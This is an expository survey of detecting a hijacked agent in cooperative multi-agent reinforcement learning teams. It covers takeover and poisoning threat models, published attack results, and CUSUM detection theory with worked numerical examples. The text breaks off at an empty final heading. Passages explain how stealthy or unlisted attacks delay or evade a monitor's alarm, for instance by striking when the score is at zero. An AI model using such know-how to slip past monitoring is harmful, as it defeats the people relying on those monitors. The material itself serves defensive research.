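# Quickest detection of corrupted agent actions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

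## What is attacked, what is observed and what counts as quick detection

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in one environment, and in the cooperative kind they all receive the same reward. Researchers have proposed cooperative teams for traffic signals, power grids, drone swarms and driving. Each agent relies on the others to do their part, so an adversary who takes over a single agent can ruin the result for the whole team.

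In quickest detection, a branch of statistics, data arrive one at a time and their distribution changes at an unknown moment. A monitor must raise an alarm soon after the change while rarely raising one before it. Here the data are one agent's actions, and the monitor runs on a teammate.

### A small team and its task

Level-based foraging is one of the games on which researchers test such teams. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) uses a version in which five agents collect four food items on an eight-by-eight grid. At each step an agent moves to a neighbouring square, tries to pick up food, or stays where it is. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) includes stricter versions. In one, the team gets the food only if all agents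 act on it at the same time. In others, an agent sees no further than one or two squares around itself.

The usual formal description of such a game is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to N;
- a set of states s (in foraging, where every agent stands and what food is left);
- for each agent i, a set of actions and a set of observations, an observation being whatever agent i can see of the state;
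- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the joint action a of all agents;
- a reward R(s, a), the same for every agent;
- a discount factor ρ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The team tries to maximise the expected discounted sum Σ ρᵗRₜ. An agent's policy, πᵢ, maps its own history of observations and actions to its next action, or to probabilities over the possible actions. Agents often pool information during training and then act separately, as in QMIX, a common training algorithm in this literature. The policies stay fixed once training ends, which matters for detection because a fixed policy gives "normal behaviour" a definite meaning, even if no teammate can see everything the policy responds to.

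### The takeover

The threat model comes from Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An adversary eavesdrops on the observations of one agent, the victim. From step t₀ on, it replaces the victim's actions with actions from its own policy, while the other agents keep following their learned policies. The team doesn't know when t₀ is or whether an attack will happen at all (with no attack, t₀ is infinite). An observer is a teammate that watches the victim. At every step, it uses its own observations and the victim's actions so far to output 0 for normal or 1 for attacked. In their 2023 paper, Kazari and colleagues let the adversary see more or less than the victim does, which affects how much damage it can do but doesn't change the observer's problem.

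An adversary can also corrupt the victim's observations instead of its actions, so that the victim's own policy picks a bad action. Teammates cannot distinguish the two attacks because they see only the victim's actions, not its inputs. A detector that works on actions therefore covers both attacks, though it cannot identify which one is happening. It also does better than self-diagnosis, where each agent checks its own observations for tampering, because self-diagnosis misses attacks that override the action and leave the observations intact.

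Poisoning, by contrast, happens during training. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) flipped the sign of the largest 10 percent of rewards while teams learned to play the combat game StarCraft II. The teams learned to run away from the enemy and won no games. Such a team has no change point in deployment because running away is its normal behaviour, and a detector trained by watching it would treat running away as the baseline. Backdoors are an intermediate case, since the adversary plants them in training and a trigger activates them in deployment. To a teammate, a backdoor activated mid-game should look much like a takeover.

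### How much harm one agent can do

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) say in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that they were the first to attack a cooperative team. They used reinforcement learning to find which action by one agent would hurt the team most, then altered that agent's observations until its network output that action. Their StarCraft II team's win rate fell from 98.9 percent to zero, and its reward fell from 20 to 9.4.

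Two years later, Guo and colleagues gave the adversary direct control of one agent, the "traitor", instead of acting through observations. They trained the traitor on the team's reward with the sign reversed, without access to the global state or to other agents' observations. The four teams, from two training algorithms on two maps, had won 97 to 100 percent of their games. With the traitor, three won no games and the fourth won about 6 percent. On the larger map, the traitor was one unit out of eleven. The samples are small (32 games each, so 6 percent is two wins), but the drop is large enough to be clear anyway.

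A corrupted agent can also cause losses by misleading its teammates. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, trained the controlled agent to steer its teammates into jointly bad actions, and they report the first successful attack of this kind on a real robot swarm. (They call the misled teammates "victims", the reverse of the usage here.) Such attacks complicate detection. The misled agents follow their proper policies, but in situations that were rare in training, so their actions may look odd too.

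Attacks published since 2025 need less information about the team, and some switch targets between steps. One attack by Andam and colleagues needs no copy of the team's policies and no record of its actions. Observations from as few as 1,000 steps can be enough to work out harmful distortions, and their second attack doesn't need even those observations. The attack in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) selects at each step which agent to deceive. The attack in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) hits one agent first and then, over the next few steps, the agents that change their behaviour most in response, which tend to be those coming to help.

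Some of the threat model's assumptions don't hold for these attacks. The model assumes a single victim that stays the same, but Chen's attack can switch victims after one step. It assumes that the takeover lasts, but the Wolfpack attack comes in bursts. It also assumes that the observer's own observations are reliable, which would not hold under an attack on every agent's observations.

### Why robust training is not enough

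One defense is to train the team to tolerate a corrupted member. Some of the best evidence on how well this works comes from a comparison that Chen and colleagues ran for another purpose. Alongside their own attack, they tested adversarial minority influence, in which the adversary directly controls one agent's actions. They tested it against ordinary teams and against teams trained with ROMANCE, which exposes a team to varied attackers during training. In the six StarCraft and simulated football scenarios that have a win rate, ordinary teams won between 5 and 39 percent of games under this attack, and ROMANCE teams won between 6 and 37 percent. The two win rates differed by at most three percentage points in every scenario.

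That is a small benefit from robust training, but the test was hard because the attack ran at every step. According to Lee and colleagues, the adversary in ROMANCE's training can attack only a limited number of times per episode, so the team had not trained against a continuous attack. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap across more than 82,000 experiments with 13 kinds of disturbance. Robustness to one kind did not carry over to another. For example, a policy that copes with noise in all agents' actions may fail when one agent's observations are noisy.

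Even if robust training worked well, it would not alert the team to an attack or identify the victim. Kazari and colleagues call this missing element situational awareness. With it, a team could evict the victim or have the other agents adjust their policies. Li, Mao and their colleagues distinguish robustness, which is performance while a disturbance lasts, from resilience, which is recovery once it has stopped. A takeover does not stop by itself, so someone has to detect it and end it before the team can recover.

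Detection protects the team only once an alarm leads to a response, and robustness is the team's only protection in the steps before the alarm.

### Delay and false alarms

The change point, t₀, is the first step at which the adversary's action replaces the victim's. A stopping rule decides at each step, using only the data so far, whether to raise the alarm, and T is the step at which it does. If T comes before t₀, the alarm is false. Otherwise T − t₀ is the detection delay, which is zero if the rule raises the alarm at the first corrupted action. The mean time to false alarm, γ, is the expected value of T when there is no attack. If episodes last 50 steps, a γ of 1,000 means one false alarm in about twenty episodes of normal play.

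Either number is easy to make perfect at the expense of the other. A rule that raises an alarm at the first step has no delay, and a rule that never raises one has no false alarms, but both are useless. The problem is to find the rule with the shortest delay among all rules whose γ is at least some chosen value. Since the delay can depend on when the attack starts and on the data observed just before it, a theorem about the delay must also specify whether it concerns the average or the worst case.

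Quickest detection differs from ordinary anomaly detection because it also matters how soon the corruption is detected. *BARD-MARL* (2026), which studies traffic-signal agents that communicate with each other, treats identifying untrustworthy agents as a separate task. Given runs of a network with faulty or malicious members, the task is to rank the agents by how anomalous they are. Such a ranking can be entirely correct but still come too late to prevent the run from failing.

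### Thirteen moves

A small example, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy, shows how much depends on the way the observer uses its data. Suppose the observer can tell whether each move takes the other agent towards the food ("on") or not ("off"). In normal play, 20 percent of moves are off, because the agent sometimes steps around a teammate or goes for something the observer cannot see. Under attack, 80 percent are off. An off move is therefore four times as probable under attack as in normal play, and an on move is four times as probable in normal play as under attack, so the two are equally strong evidence in opposite directions. The observer adds a point for each off move, subtracts one for each on move, never lets the score fall below zero, and raises the alarm at three. This is the simplest case of a procedure that statisticians call CUSUM. In the sequence below, the attack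 begins at step 9.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move | on | on | off | on | on | on | off | on | off | off | on | off | off |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The alarm comes at step 13, a delay of four steps. The two stray moves in normal play don't trigger a false alarm because the moves after them cancel out their effect.

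An observer that judged each move alone would have raised a false alarm at step 3. Such an early alarm is expected, because one move in five is off even without an attack, so the mean time to false alarm is five steps. This observer could raise fewer false alarms by ignoring most off moves at random, but then it would ignore most of the attack too. By standard random-walk arithmetic, the running score has a mean time to false alarm of 135 steps and, if it is at zero when the attack starts, raises the alarm after an average of 4.5 corrupted moves. To match those 135 steps, the observer that judges each move alone would have to ignore 26 of every 27 off moves, and it would need about 34 corrupted moves to detect the attack. Setting the alarm at four points instead of three increases the running score's mean time to false alarm to 560 steps and its average detection delay to about 6 corrupted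 moves. The observer that judges each move alone would need 140 corrupted moves to match that false-alarm rate.

Waiting until the end of a 50-step episode delays the verdict until 41 steps after the attack began, when the food is probably lost anyway. The longer record doesn't always help either. If the attack starts at step 46, the expected number of off moves in the whole episode rises from 10 to 13, which is about one standard deviation and hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between episodes. But the running score, even starting from zero, reaches three within those last five steps about 80 percent of the time. Accumulating evidence helps only if old, normal data cannot mask the new data, and the floor at zero prevents this masking.

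The example simplifies the problem by giving the observer the correct probabilities for normal play and for the attack, and by keeping them constant. In a real game, the normal move depends on the situation, so the probabilities change from step to step. Kazari and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that the usual sequential tests do not apply directly for this reason.

### What the observer has to see

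The running score is computed from an agent's actions, so the detector needs access to them. Kazari and colleagues call agent j an observable neighbour of agent i if i has access to the sequence of j's actions. For distributed detection, they require every agent to be an observable neighbour of at least one other. The access can be indirect. For example, a drone that sees another drone's position at every step can work out how the other moved.

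The observed action must be the one that was actually executed. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study a team that sees only its planned actions, the rewards and the states, while hidden agents overwrite the plan before it takes effect. They construct two one-step games in which the same overwriting leaves identical public records, although the worst the attacker could have done differs between the two. From such records, no learning method can reliably find the policy that is safest in the worst case, even if it knows which agent is compromised. Their theorem concerns guarantees of return and does not mention alarms, but the same observation problem applies to detection. A detector that sees the plan but not the executed action must infer the action from its consequences, and several different actions may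 have the same consequences.

Seeing the action is still not enough if the observer cannot tell what the action should have been. If the observer's data have the same distribution with and without the attack, then so does the alarm time under any stopping rule, and a true alarm takes as long on average as a false one. This can happen even when the attack does damage, because the observer judges from its own partial view. For example, if a forager walks past food outside the observer's field of vision, the move looks ordinary to the observer. A closer teammate might see the food, which is a reason to have more than one observer for each agent.

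## Detection when the attacker's policy is known

This section assumes that the observer knows both the victim's normal policy and the policy the adversary would use to choose the victim's actions. A real observer would rarely know the adversary's policy, but statisticians have worked out this case most fully, and the shortest delay possible with this knowledge is a lower bound on the delay of any detector without it.

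In a setting simpler than a game, the observations are independent, and each observation x has distribution p₀ before the change point and p₁ after it.

### A test between two hypotheses

The log-likelihood ratio of an observation is l(x) = log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), with natural logarithms here and below. It is positive if x is more probable under attack and negative if x is more probable in normal operation. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, build the theory on the average of this quantity. Under attack the average is the KL divergence,

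D(p₁‖p₀) = Σ p₁(x) log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)),

which is positive unless the two distributions are identical. In normal operation the average is −D(p₀‖p₁), which is negative. So a sum of log-likelihood ratios tends to rise under attack and to fall otherwise.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, uses this sum to decide between two hypotheses, "attack" and "normal". The tester keeps adding terms to l(x₁) + l(x₂) + … while the sum stays between a lower and an upper limit. The tester accepts "attack" if the sum reaches the upper limit and "normal" if it reaches the lower one. If α is the tolerated probability of wrongly accepting "attack" and β that of wrongly accepting "normal", the upper limit is roughly log(1/α) and the lower limit is roughly log β. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error probabilities this low needs fewer observations on average, whichever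 hypothesis is true. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews this result and its later extensions.

The test does not fit a takeover, because it assumes that the data come either all from p₀ or all from p₁, while the victim switches partway through. If the observer ran the test from the start of an episode, the sum would probably reach the lower limit within a few steps, and the observer would conclude that there was no attack and stop watching. Without the lower limit, the sum would keep falling throughout normal play, and the data from before the attack would make it harder to detect.

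### Restarting the test at every step

Page's CUSUM procedure of 1954 solves this problem. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) describes it as a set of Wald's tests, one for each step at which the attack might have begun. At step t, the test for an attack that began at step k has the sum l(k) + … + l(t), and the observer raises the alarm as soon as any of these sums reaches a threshold b. Only the largest sum matters, so let R(t) be that sum, or zero if all the sums are negative.

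The observer doesn't have to store the separate sums. At step t they all change by the same amount, l(t), so whichever was largest stays largest. Its only rival is the possibility that the attack has not begun yet, which has a sum of zero. Therefore

R(0) = 0 and R(t) = max(0, R(t−1) + l(t)).

The reset to zero is thus part of an exact maximisation. It happens when, for every possible starting step, the data since that step are more likely under normal operation than under attack. In the thirteen-move example above, an off move had a log-likelihood ratio of log 4 and an on move −log 4, so one point in that example equals about 1.39 in the statistic used here.

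The observer that judged each move alone in that example was using a Shewhart chart, an older method from factory quality control. According to Xie and colleagues, a Shewhart chart has the best chance of raising the alarm at the step when the change happens, for a given rate of false alarms. But on average it takes longer than CUSUM to detect the change, as that example showed.

### Two measures of the worst delay

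No stopping rule gives the shortest delay for every possible change point at once, so theorists compare rules by their worst case. Lorden's criterion (1971) takes the worst change point and also the worst data before it:

the largest value, over t₀ and over x₁, …, x_{t₀−1}, of E[(T − t₀)⁺ | x₁, …, x_{t₀−1}],

where (T − t₀)⁺ is the delay, or zero if the alarm came early. (Lorden also counted the step of the alarm itself, which adds one.) Pollak's criterion (1985) takes the worst change point but averages over the data before it, given that no false alarm has occurred: the largest value, over t₀, of E[T − t₀ | T ≥ t₀]. It is never larger than Lorden's.

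Lorden's criterion is the safer choice for the takeover model. It can look too pessimistic because it assumes the least helpful data before the attack, but *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reports an interpretation by Moustakides that makes it more natural for security problems. The expected delay an adversary can force is Lorden's if it sees the monitored data and uses them to decide when to strike, and Pollak's if it cannot see them. The adversary in the takeover model eavesdrops on the victim, so it can see at least some of what the observer sees and could wait to strike until the score is at zero.

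For CUSUM on independent data, the two criteria give the same worst-case delay. The score is never below zero, so it has furthest to rise to the threshold when it starts from zero, as it always does when the attack begins at step 1. A simulation can therefore measure the worst-case delay by starting the attack at the first step.

### How short the delay can be

Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal in the limit as γ, the mean time to false alarm, goes to infinity. Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion at every γ, meaning that no rule with a mean time to false alarm of at least γ has a shorter worst-case delay. The result requires independent observations and known distributions. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) points out that it also requires a threshold at which the mean time to false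 alarm is exactly γ. Strictly, the result applies to a version of the score that can fall below zero for a step, but Veeravalli and Banerjee note that both versions cross any positive threshold at the same time.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has a stronger guarantee than CUSUM under Pollak's criterion. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting steps, whereas CUSUM takes the largest. As γ grows, its delay stays within a constant number of steps of the best possible.

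To first order, the shortest possible delay is

log γ / D(p₁‖p₀).

The numerator comes from the threshold. In normal operation the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x) averages exactly 1, because Σ p₀(x) · p₁(x)/p₀(x) = Σ p₁(x) = 1. The product of the ratios from any fixed starting step also averages 1, and the probability that it ever reaches eᵇ is at most e⁻ᵇ. CUSUM starts a new test at every step, and each test has at most this probability of ever causing a false alarm. Lorden showed that the mean time to false alarm is then at least eᵇ, so setting b = log γ guarantees a mean time of at least γ.

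Under attack, the score rises by D(p₁‖p₀) per step on average, so it takes about b/D(p₁‖p₀) steps to reach the threshold b.

No other rule can be much faster. A run of L corrupted observations has a log-likelihood ratio of about D·L, so such a run is about e^(D·L) times less likely in normal operation than under attack. A rule that reliably detects attacks within L steps must raise the alarm on such runs, even when they occur in normal operation. It therefore raises a false alarm about once every e^(D·L) steps, up to factors that don't matter in the limit. For false alarms to occur at most once every γ steps, L must be at least about log γ / D.

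"First order" means that the ratio between the true delay and the formula approaches 1 as γ goes to infinity. The formula can still be wrong by a fixed number of steps, which may be a large part of the delay at realistic values of γ. It is more reliable for estimating how much a stricter limit on false alarms lengthens the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 2.3/D steps.

### An example with four actions

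Suppose the victim has four actions, a to d, and chooses among them with the same probabilities at every step. The table gives these probabilities for normal play and for two attacks, with the log-likelihood ratio l for each attack.

| Action | Normal | Blatant attack | l (blatant) | Stealthy attack | l (stealthy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.95 | 0.5 | −0.34 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | +1.95 | 0.3 | +1.10 |
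| c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The KL divergence is 0.7 × 1.95 − 0.1 × 1.95 ≈ 1.17 for the blatant attack and 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 0.34 ≈ 0.16 for the stealthy one. Let γ be 10,000 steps, which allows one false alarm in about 400 episodes of 25 steps. The threshold is then log 10,000 ≈ 9.21, and the formula gives a delay of 9.21/1.17 ≈ 8 steps for the blatant attack and 9.21/0.16 ≈ 57 steps for the stealthy one.

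In the sequence below, the blatant attack begins at step 5. One row shows the score of an observer that expects the blatant attack, and the other shows the score of one that expects the stealthy attack.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | a | b | a | a | b | b | c | b | a | b | b | b |
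| R, expecting blatant | 0 | 1.95 | 0 | 0 | 1.95 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 5.84 | 3.89 | 5.84 | 7.78 | 9.73 |
| R, expecting stealthy | 0 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 1.52 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 3.72 | 3.39 | 4.48 | 5.58 | 6.68 |

The observer that expects the blatant attack raises the alarm at step 12, on the eighth corrupted action. Action c leaves the score unchanged because it is equally likely with and without the attack.

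With episodes of 25 steps, the observer will usually catch a blatant attack that starts by about step 18. A whole episode of the stealthy attack adds only about 4.0 to the score on average, less than half the alarm threshold, so an observer that resets its score to zero each episode will usually miss it. If the observer carries its score over from one episode to the next, it should catch the attack in the third episode, provided the adversary still controls the victim by then.

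The stealthy attack also alters more actions before it is caught. It changes one action in five from a to b, while the blatant attack changes three in five. By the time of the alarm, the stealthy attack has altered about 11 actions (57 × 0.2) and the blatant one about 5 (8 × 0.6). This happens because, for small deviations, the KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the deviation, so an adversary that interferes half as often takes about four times as long to detect.

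These delays come from the first-order formula, and a random-walk calculation gives similar values. At a threshold of 9.21, the alarm takes 8.1 corrupted actions on average for the blatant attack and about 55 for the stealthy one. False alarms are much rarer than required, because log γ is only a safe upper bound on the threshold needed. The mean time to a false alarm is about 33,000 steps for the observer that expects the blatant attack and about 140,000 for the one that expects the stealthy attack. For the stealthy attack, a threshold of about 6.6 would give the required 10,000 steps and cut the average delay to about 38 corrupted actions, which is still longer than an episode.

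For the blatant attack, no threshold gives a mean time of exactly 10,000 steps, because the score moves in jumps of 1.95. A threshold of four net jumps gives a mean time of 4,660 steps, and a threshold of five gives 32,670. Moustakides's condition on the threshold rules out this situation.

These results assume that the observer expects the right attack. If it expects the blatant attack but faces the stealthy one, its score changes by 0.3 × 1.95 − 0.5 × 1.95 ≈ −0.39 per step on average. The score therefore keeps falling back to zero during the attack, and the alarm takes 123 corrupted actions on average. An observer that expects the stealthy attack but faces the blatant one detects it after only about 13 corrupted actions.

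### What cancels when everything is visible

An observer who sees the state and all the agents' actions can compute the log-likelihood ratio without a model of the whole environment. This holds even though the victim's action probabilities depend on the state, which depends on every agent's earlier actions.

Let agent i be the victim, with normal policy πᵢ, and let the adversary's policy be π̃. For simplicity, let every policy depend only on the current state. In normal operation, the probability of what the observer sees at step t, given everything before, is

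P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × πᵢ(aᵢ | sₜ) × (the product of πⱼ(aⱼ | sₜ) over all the other agents j).

Under attack, π̃(aᵢ | sₜ) takes the place of πᵢ(aᵢ | sₜ), and nothing else changes. The adversary has not altered the rules of the environment, and the teammates still follow their own policies. They may well act differently because the attack has put them in unusual states, but their probabilities given the state are the same. In the ratio of the two expressions, the transition probability and the teammates' policies cancel, which leaves

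l(t) = log(π̃(aᵢ | sₜ) / πᵢ(aᵢ | sₜ)).

The CUSUM score is then the running sum of these terms, with the reset. The same cancellation works for policies that depend on a longer history, if the observer sees that history too.

Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, study the reverse problem, in which the environment changes and the agent's policy stays the same. The policy then cancels out of the likelihood ratio, leaving the ratio of transition probabilities. This version is harder to use in practice because it requires knowing those probabilities, whereas detecting a corrupted teammate requires only the teammate's normal policy and the attacker's. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) does not need the transition probabilities because it runs a cruder CUSUM on the rewards.

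The environment still affects the delay, because it helps to determine which states the victim visits. In the long run the score gains

I = Σ μ(s) × D(π̃(· | s) ‖ πᵢ(· | s))

per step, where μ(s) is the share of time that the team spends in state s under attack. This I takes the place of the KL divergence in the delay formula. Suppose the adversary plays the blatant attack from the example in one step out of ten and otherwise copies the normal policy. Then I is about 0.117, and the formula gives a delay of 79 steps.

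Banerjee and colleagues found that the actions that maximise reward may be poor for detecting a change, and that an agent can do better overall by sometimes choosing more revealing actions. Teammates should also be able to give up some reward to steer the game towards states in which a corrupted victim would have to act differently from how it normally does.

Many trained agents choose actions deterministically. An agent trained with QMIX, for example, normally takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the observer knew such an agent's policy and saw everything the agent sees, any other action would have probability zero under normal behavior and an infinite log-likelihood ratio. The observer could then raise the alarm at the first wrong action with no risk of a false alarm. The theory excludes this case by assuming a finite KL divergence. With such a victim, the observer needs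 to accumulate evidence over several actions only because it usually doesn't see what the victim sees.

### Why nothing cancels under partial observation

Now let the observer see only its own surroundings and the victim's actions. Write h for whatever the victim's policy responds to and the observer cannot see. The normal probability of an action becomes an average over the possibilities:

p₀(a | the observer's past data) = Σ P(h | the observer's past data) × πᵢ(a | h).

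The probability under attack is a similar average, with π̃ in place of πᵢ and different weights. To compute the weights, the observer needs the transition probabilities and the teammates' policies. These now appear in two different sums, so they do not cancel in the ratio.

When the observer cannot see everything the victim sees, the value of an action as evidence depends on everything that came before it. Suppose food lies to the left or the right of the victim, each with probability 0.5, and stays there for several steps. In normal play the victim steps towards the food with probability 0.9, and under attack it steps away with probability 0.9. An observer that saw the food would get a log-likelihood ratio of log 9 ≈ 2.20 from each step away from it. An observer that cannot see the food learns nothing about whether there is an attack from the first step, because left and right are equally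 probable in both cases. After one normal step to the left, it believes with probability 0.9 that the food is on the left. If the next step goes right, the log-likelihood ratio for an attack that starts at that step is 1.52. After three normal steps to the left, the same step to the right would give 2.19.

The simple recursion also fails, because it relied on every possible starting step receiving the same l(t). Suppose the victim goes left three times and then right twice. If the attack began at step 4, the food is almost certainly on the left, and the second step to the right has a probability of 0.90. If the attack began at step 1, the food is probably on the right, and the same step has a probability of 0.11. The observer therefore has to keep a separate sum and a separate belief about the food for each possible starting step.

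Some attacks leave no evidence. If the victim has been stepping away from the food since step 1, its moves look exactly like those of a normal agent with food on the other side. If the food moves to a random side every few steps, even an attack that begins partway through leaves evidence only until the food next moves.

### What Lai proved for dependent data

Until the 1990s, according to *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015), most work on optimal change detection assumed independent observations. Lai's paper of 1998 extended the theory to dependent ones. The generalised CUSUM has the same form as before, but each term compares conditional probabilities given all the earlier data:

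l(t) = log(p₁(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / p₀(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

A threshold of log γ still guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. The delay result also requires the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the attack begins to converge to some positive number I. If the sum of these ratios is very unlikely to grow much faster than I per step, whatever the change point and the data before it, then no stopping rule has a worst-case delay shorter than log γ / I to first order. If the sum is also very unlikely to grow much more slowly, the generalised CUSUM achieves that delay under both Lorden's and Pollak's criteria.

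Lai's theorem is weaker than Moustakides's because it holds only in the limit of large γ and does not show that CUSUM is the best rule at any particular γ. Even the fully observed game falls under Lai's theorem rather than Moustakides's, because the log-likelihood ratios depend on the state and successive states are related. If the policies depend only on the current state, the states and actions form a Markov chain. For a change from one Markov chain to another, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (2025) shows that, under mild conditions, the log-ratio of their transition densities has the property CUSUM relies on: its average is negative before the change and positive after it.

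Partial observation leads to a hidden Markov model, in which the data depend on an underlying chain that the observer doesn't see. Fuh (2004), in *Asymptotic operating characteristics of an optimal change point detection*, cites a 2003 proof that CUSUM is optimal in Lorden's sense for such models, again in the limit, when the hidden chain has a finite number of states. A grid game played by agents with simple memories would qualify if its chain also meets the other conditions. Recurrent neural networks have continuous-valued memory, so the proof does not directly cover agents that use them.

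*Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) cites more general conditions by Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2022) for data whose distribution keeps changing. These conditions do not cover the example in which the food keeps moving to a random side, because the evidence there stops growing soon after the attack begins. No positive rate I therefore exists, and no choice of stopping rule would help.

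Even where the theorem applies, CUSUM can take a lot of computation because, as Tartakovsky and colleagues note, its recursion generally fails for dependent data. Lai reduced the computation by considering only starting steps within a recent window. Lai also limited false alarms differently for this version, requiring the probability of one within any stretch as long as the window to stay below a chosen α. This limit suits episodes, since people who run a team may care more about the chance of a false alarm per episode than about the mean time between false alarms. But the window has to be at least about log(1/α)/I steps long, which is roughly the detection delay. A 25-step window would be too short for the stealthy attack in the four-action example. Even with a window, the observer still needs a long memory, because Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that the conditional probabilities depend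 on the entire history unless the dependence reaches back only a fixed number of steps.

Short episodes weaken the guarantee further. Lai's result holds as γ, and with it the delay log γ / I, grows without limit. In a game that ends after 25 steps, an attack with a small I is over before the result applies, unless the observer can carry its evidence into the next episode.

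## Detection when the attacker's policy is unknown

An observer that doesn't know the adversary's policy can guess one and run the CUSUM for that guess. Some wrong guesses only lengthen the delay, while others make the attack very hard to detect at all.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Let p₀ be the distribution of the victim's actions in normal play, q the attack for which the observer built the CUSUM, and g the attack that actually happens. During the attack, the average change in the score per step is

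Σ g(x) log(q(x)/p₀(x)) = D(g‖p₀) − D(g‖q).

The first KL divergence measures how far the attack is from normal play, and the second how far it is from the guess. The score tends to rise only if the attack is closer to the guess than to normal play.

In the four-action example, where both attacks replace some of the victim's usual a's with b's, the stealthy attack has a KL divergence of 0.16 from normal play and 0.55 from the blatant attack. Under the stealthy attack, the score of a CUSUM built for the blatant one therefore falls by 0.39 per step on average. Chance fluctuations still carry the score to the threshold eventually, but they also cause the false alarms, so making false alarms rarer delays the true alarm much longer. Raising the threshold by one more jump of 1.95 lengthens the mean time to false alarm from about 33,000 steps to 229,000, and the delay from 123 corrupted actions to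 225. A CUSUM built for the stealthy attack would need only about 12 more corrupted actions for the same sevenfold reduction in false alarms. In general, the delay grows with log γ if the score tends to rise under attack, and as a power of γ if it tends to fall (here roughly γ^0.26).

The opposite error, using a CUSUM built for the stealthy attack when the attack is blatant, is mild. Its statistic grows by 1.17 − 0.43 ≈ 0.74 per step, so the first-order delay at γ = 10,000 is 12.5 steps instead of 8.

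A CUSUM designed for a weak attack can still fail if the adversary uses a different action from the one assumed. Suppose the adversary replaces one action in five with c instead of b. This attack is exactly as far from normal play as the stealthy attack. But the CUSUM built for the stealthy attack treats only b as evidence of an attack, so its average increment is about −0.06 per step.

### A list of possible attacks

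If the observer can list K possible attacks, it can run one CUSUM for each and raise the alarm when any CUSUM statistic reaches the threshold. In a game, each attack would be a whole policy, such as one the team's designers trained to minimise the team's reward.

Running more CUSUMs creates more opportunities for a false alarm, and raising the threshold b from log γ to log(Kγ) compensates for this. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) proves this for parallel tests with data windows of different lengths, and the same argument works for a list of K attacks. The argument uses the Shiryaev–Roberts sum of likelihood ratios, which is at least as large as its largest term. Each ratio averages 1 in normal play, so the mean of each sum at the time of the alarm equals the mean number of steps taken, and the K sums together average K times that number.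 At least one sum has reached eᵇ when the alarm comes, so the mean time to false alarm is at least eᵇ/K, which equals γ when b = log(Kγ).

Listing K attacks instead of one adds log K / D steps to the first-order delay. With three attacks on the list (the blatant one, the stealthy one and its variant), the threshold for γ = 10,000 rises from 9.2 to 10.3. The first-order delay rises from 7.9 to 8.8 steps for the blatant attack and from 57 to 64 for the other two. A list of 100 attacks would add about 4 steps for the blatant attack and 29 for the stealthy one. The detector performs K updates per step.

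A mixture test instead gives the attacks weights that add up to 1, and raises the alarm when the weighted average of the K statistics (before taking logarithms) reaches γ. The delay in detecting an attack with weight w is then at most about log(γ/w)/D, so the observer can give more weight to attacks it considers more likely. The average can also run over infinitely many attacks, although the observer usually has to approximate it with a finite number. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number needed depends on the threshold and on the size of the gap between normal behaviour and the possible attacks.

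An attack missing from the list can still be detected if it is closer to some listed attack than to normal play. The drift formula applies to each CUSUM separately, so the score for that listed attack tends to rise.

### Fitting the attack to the data

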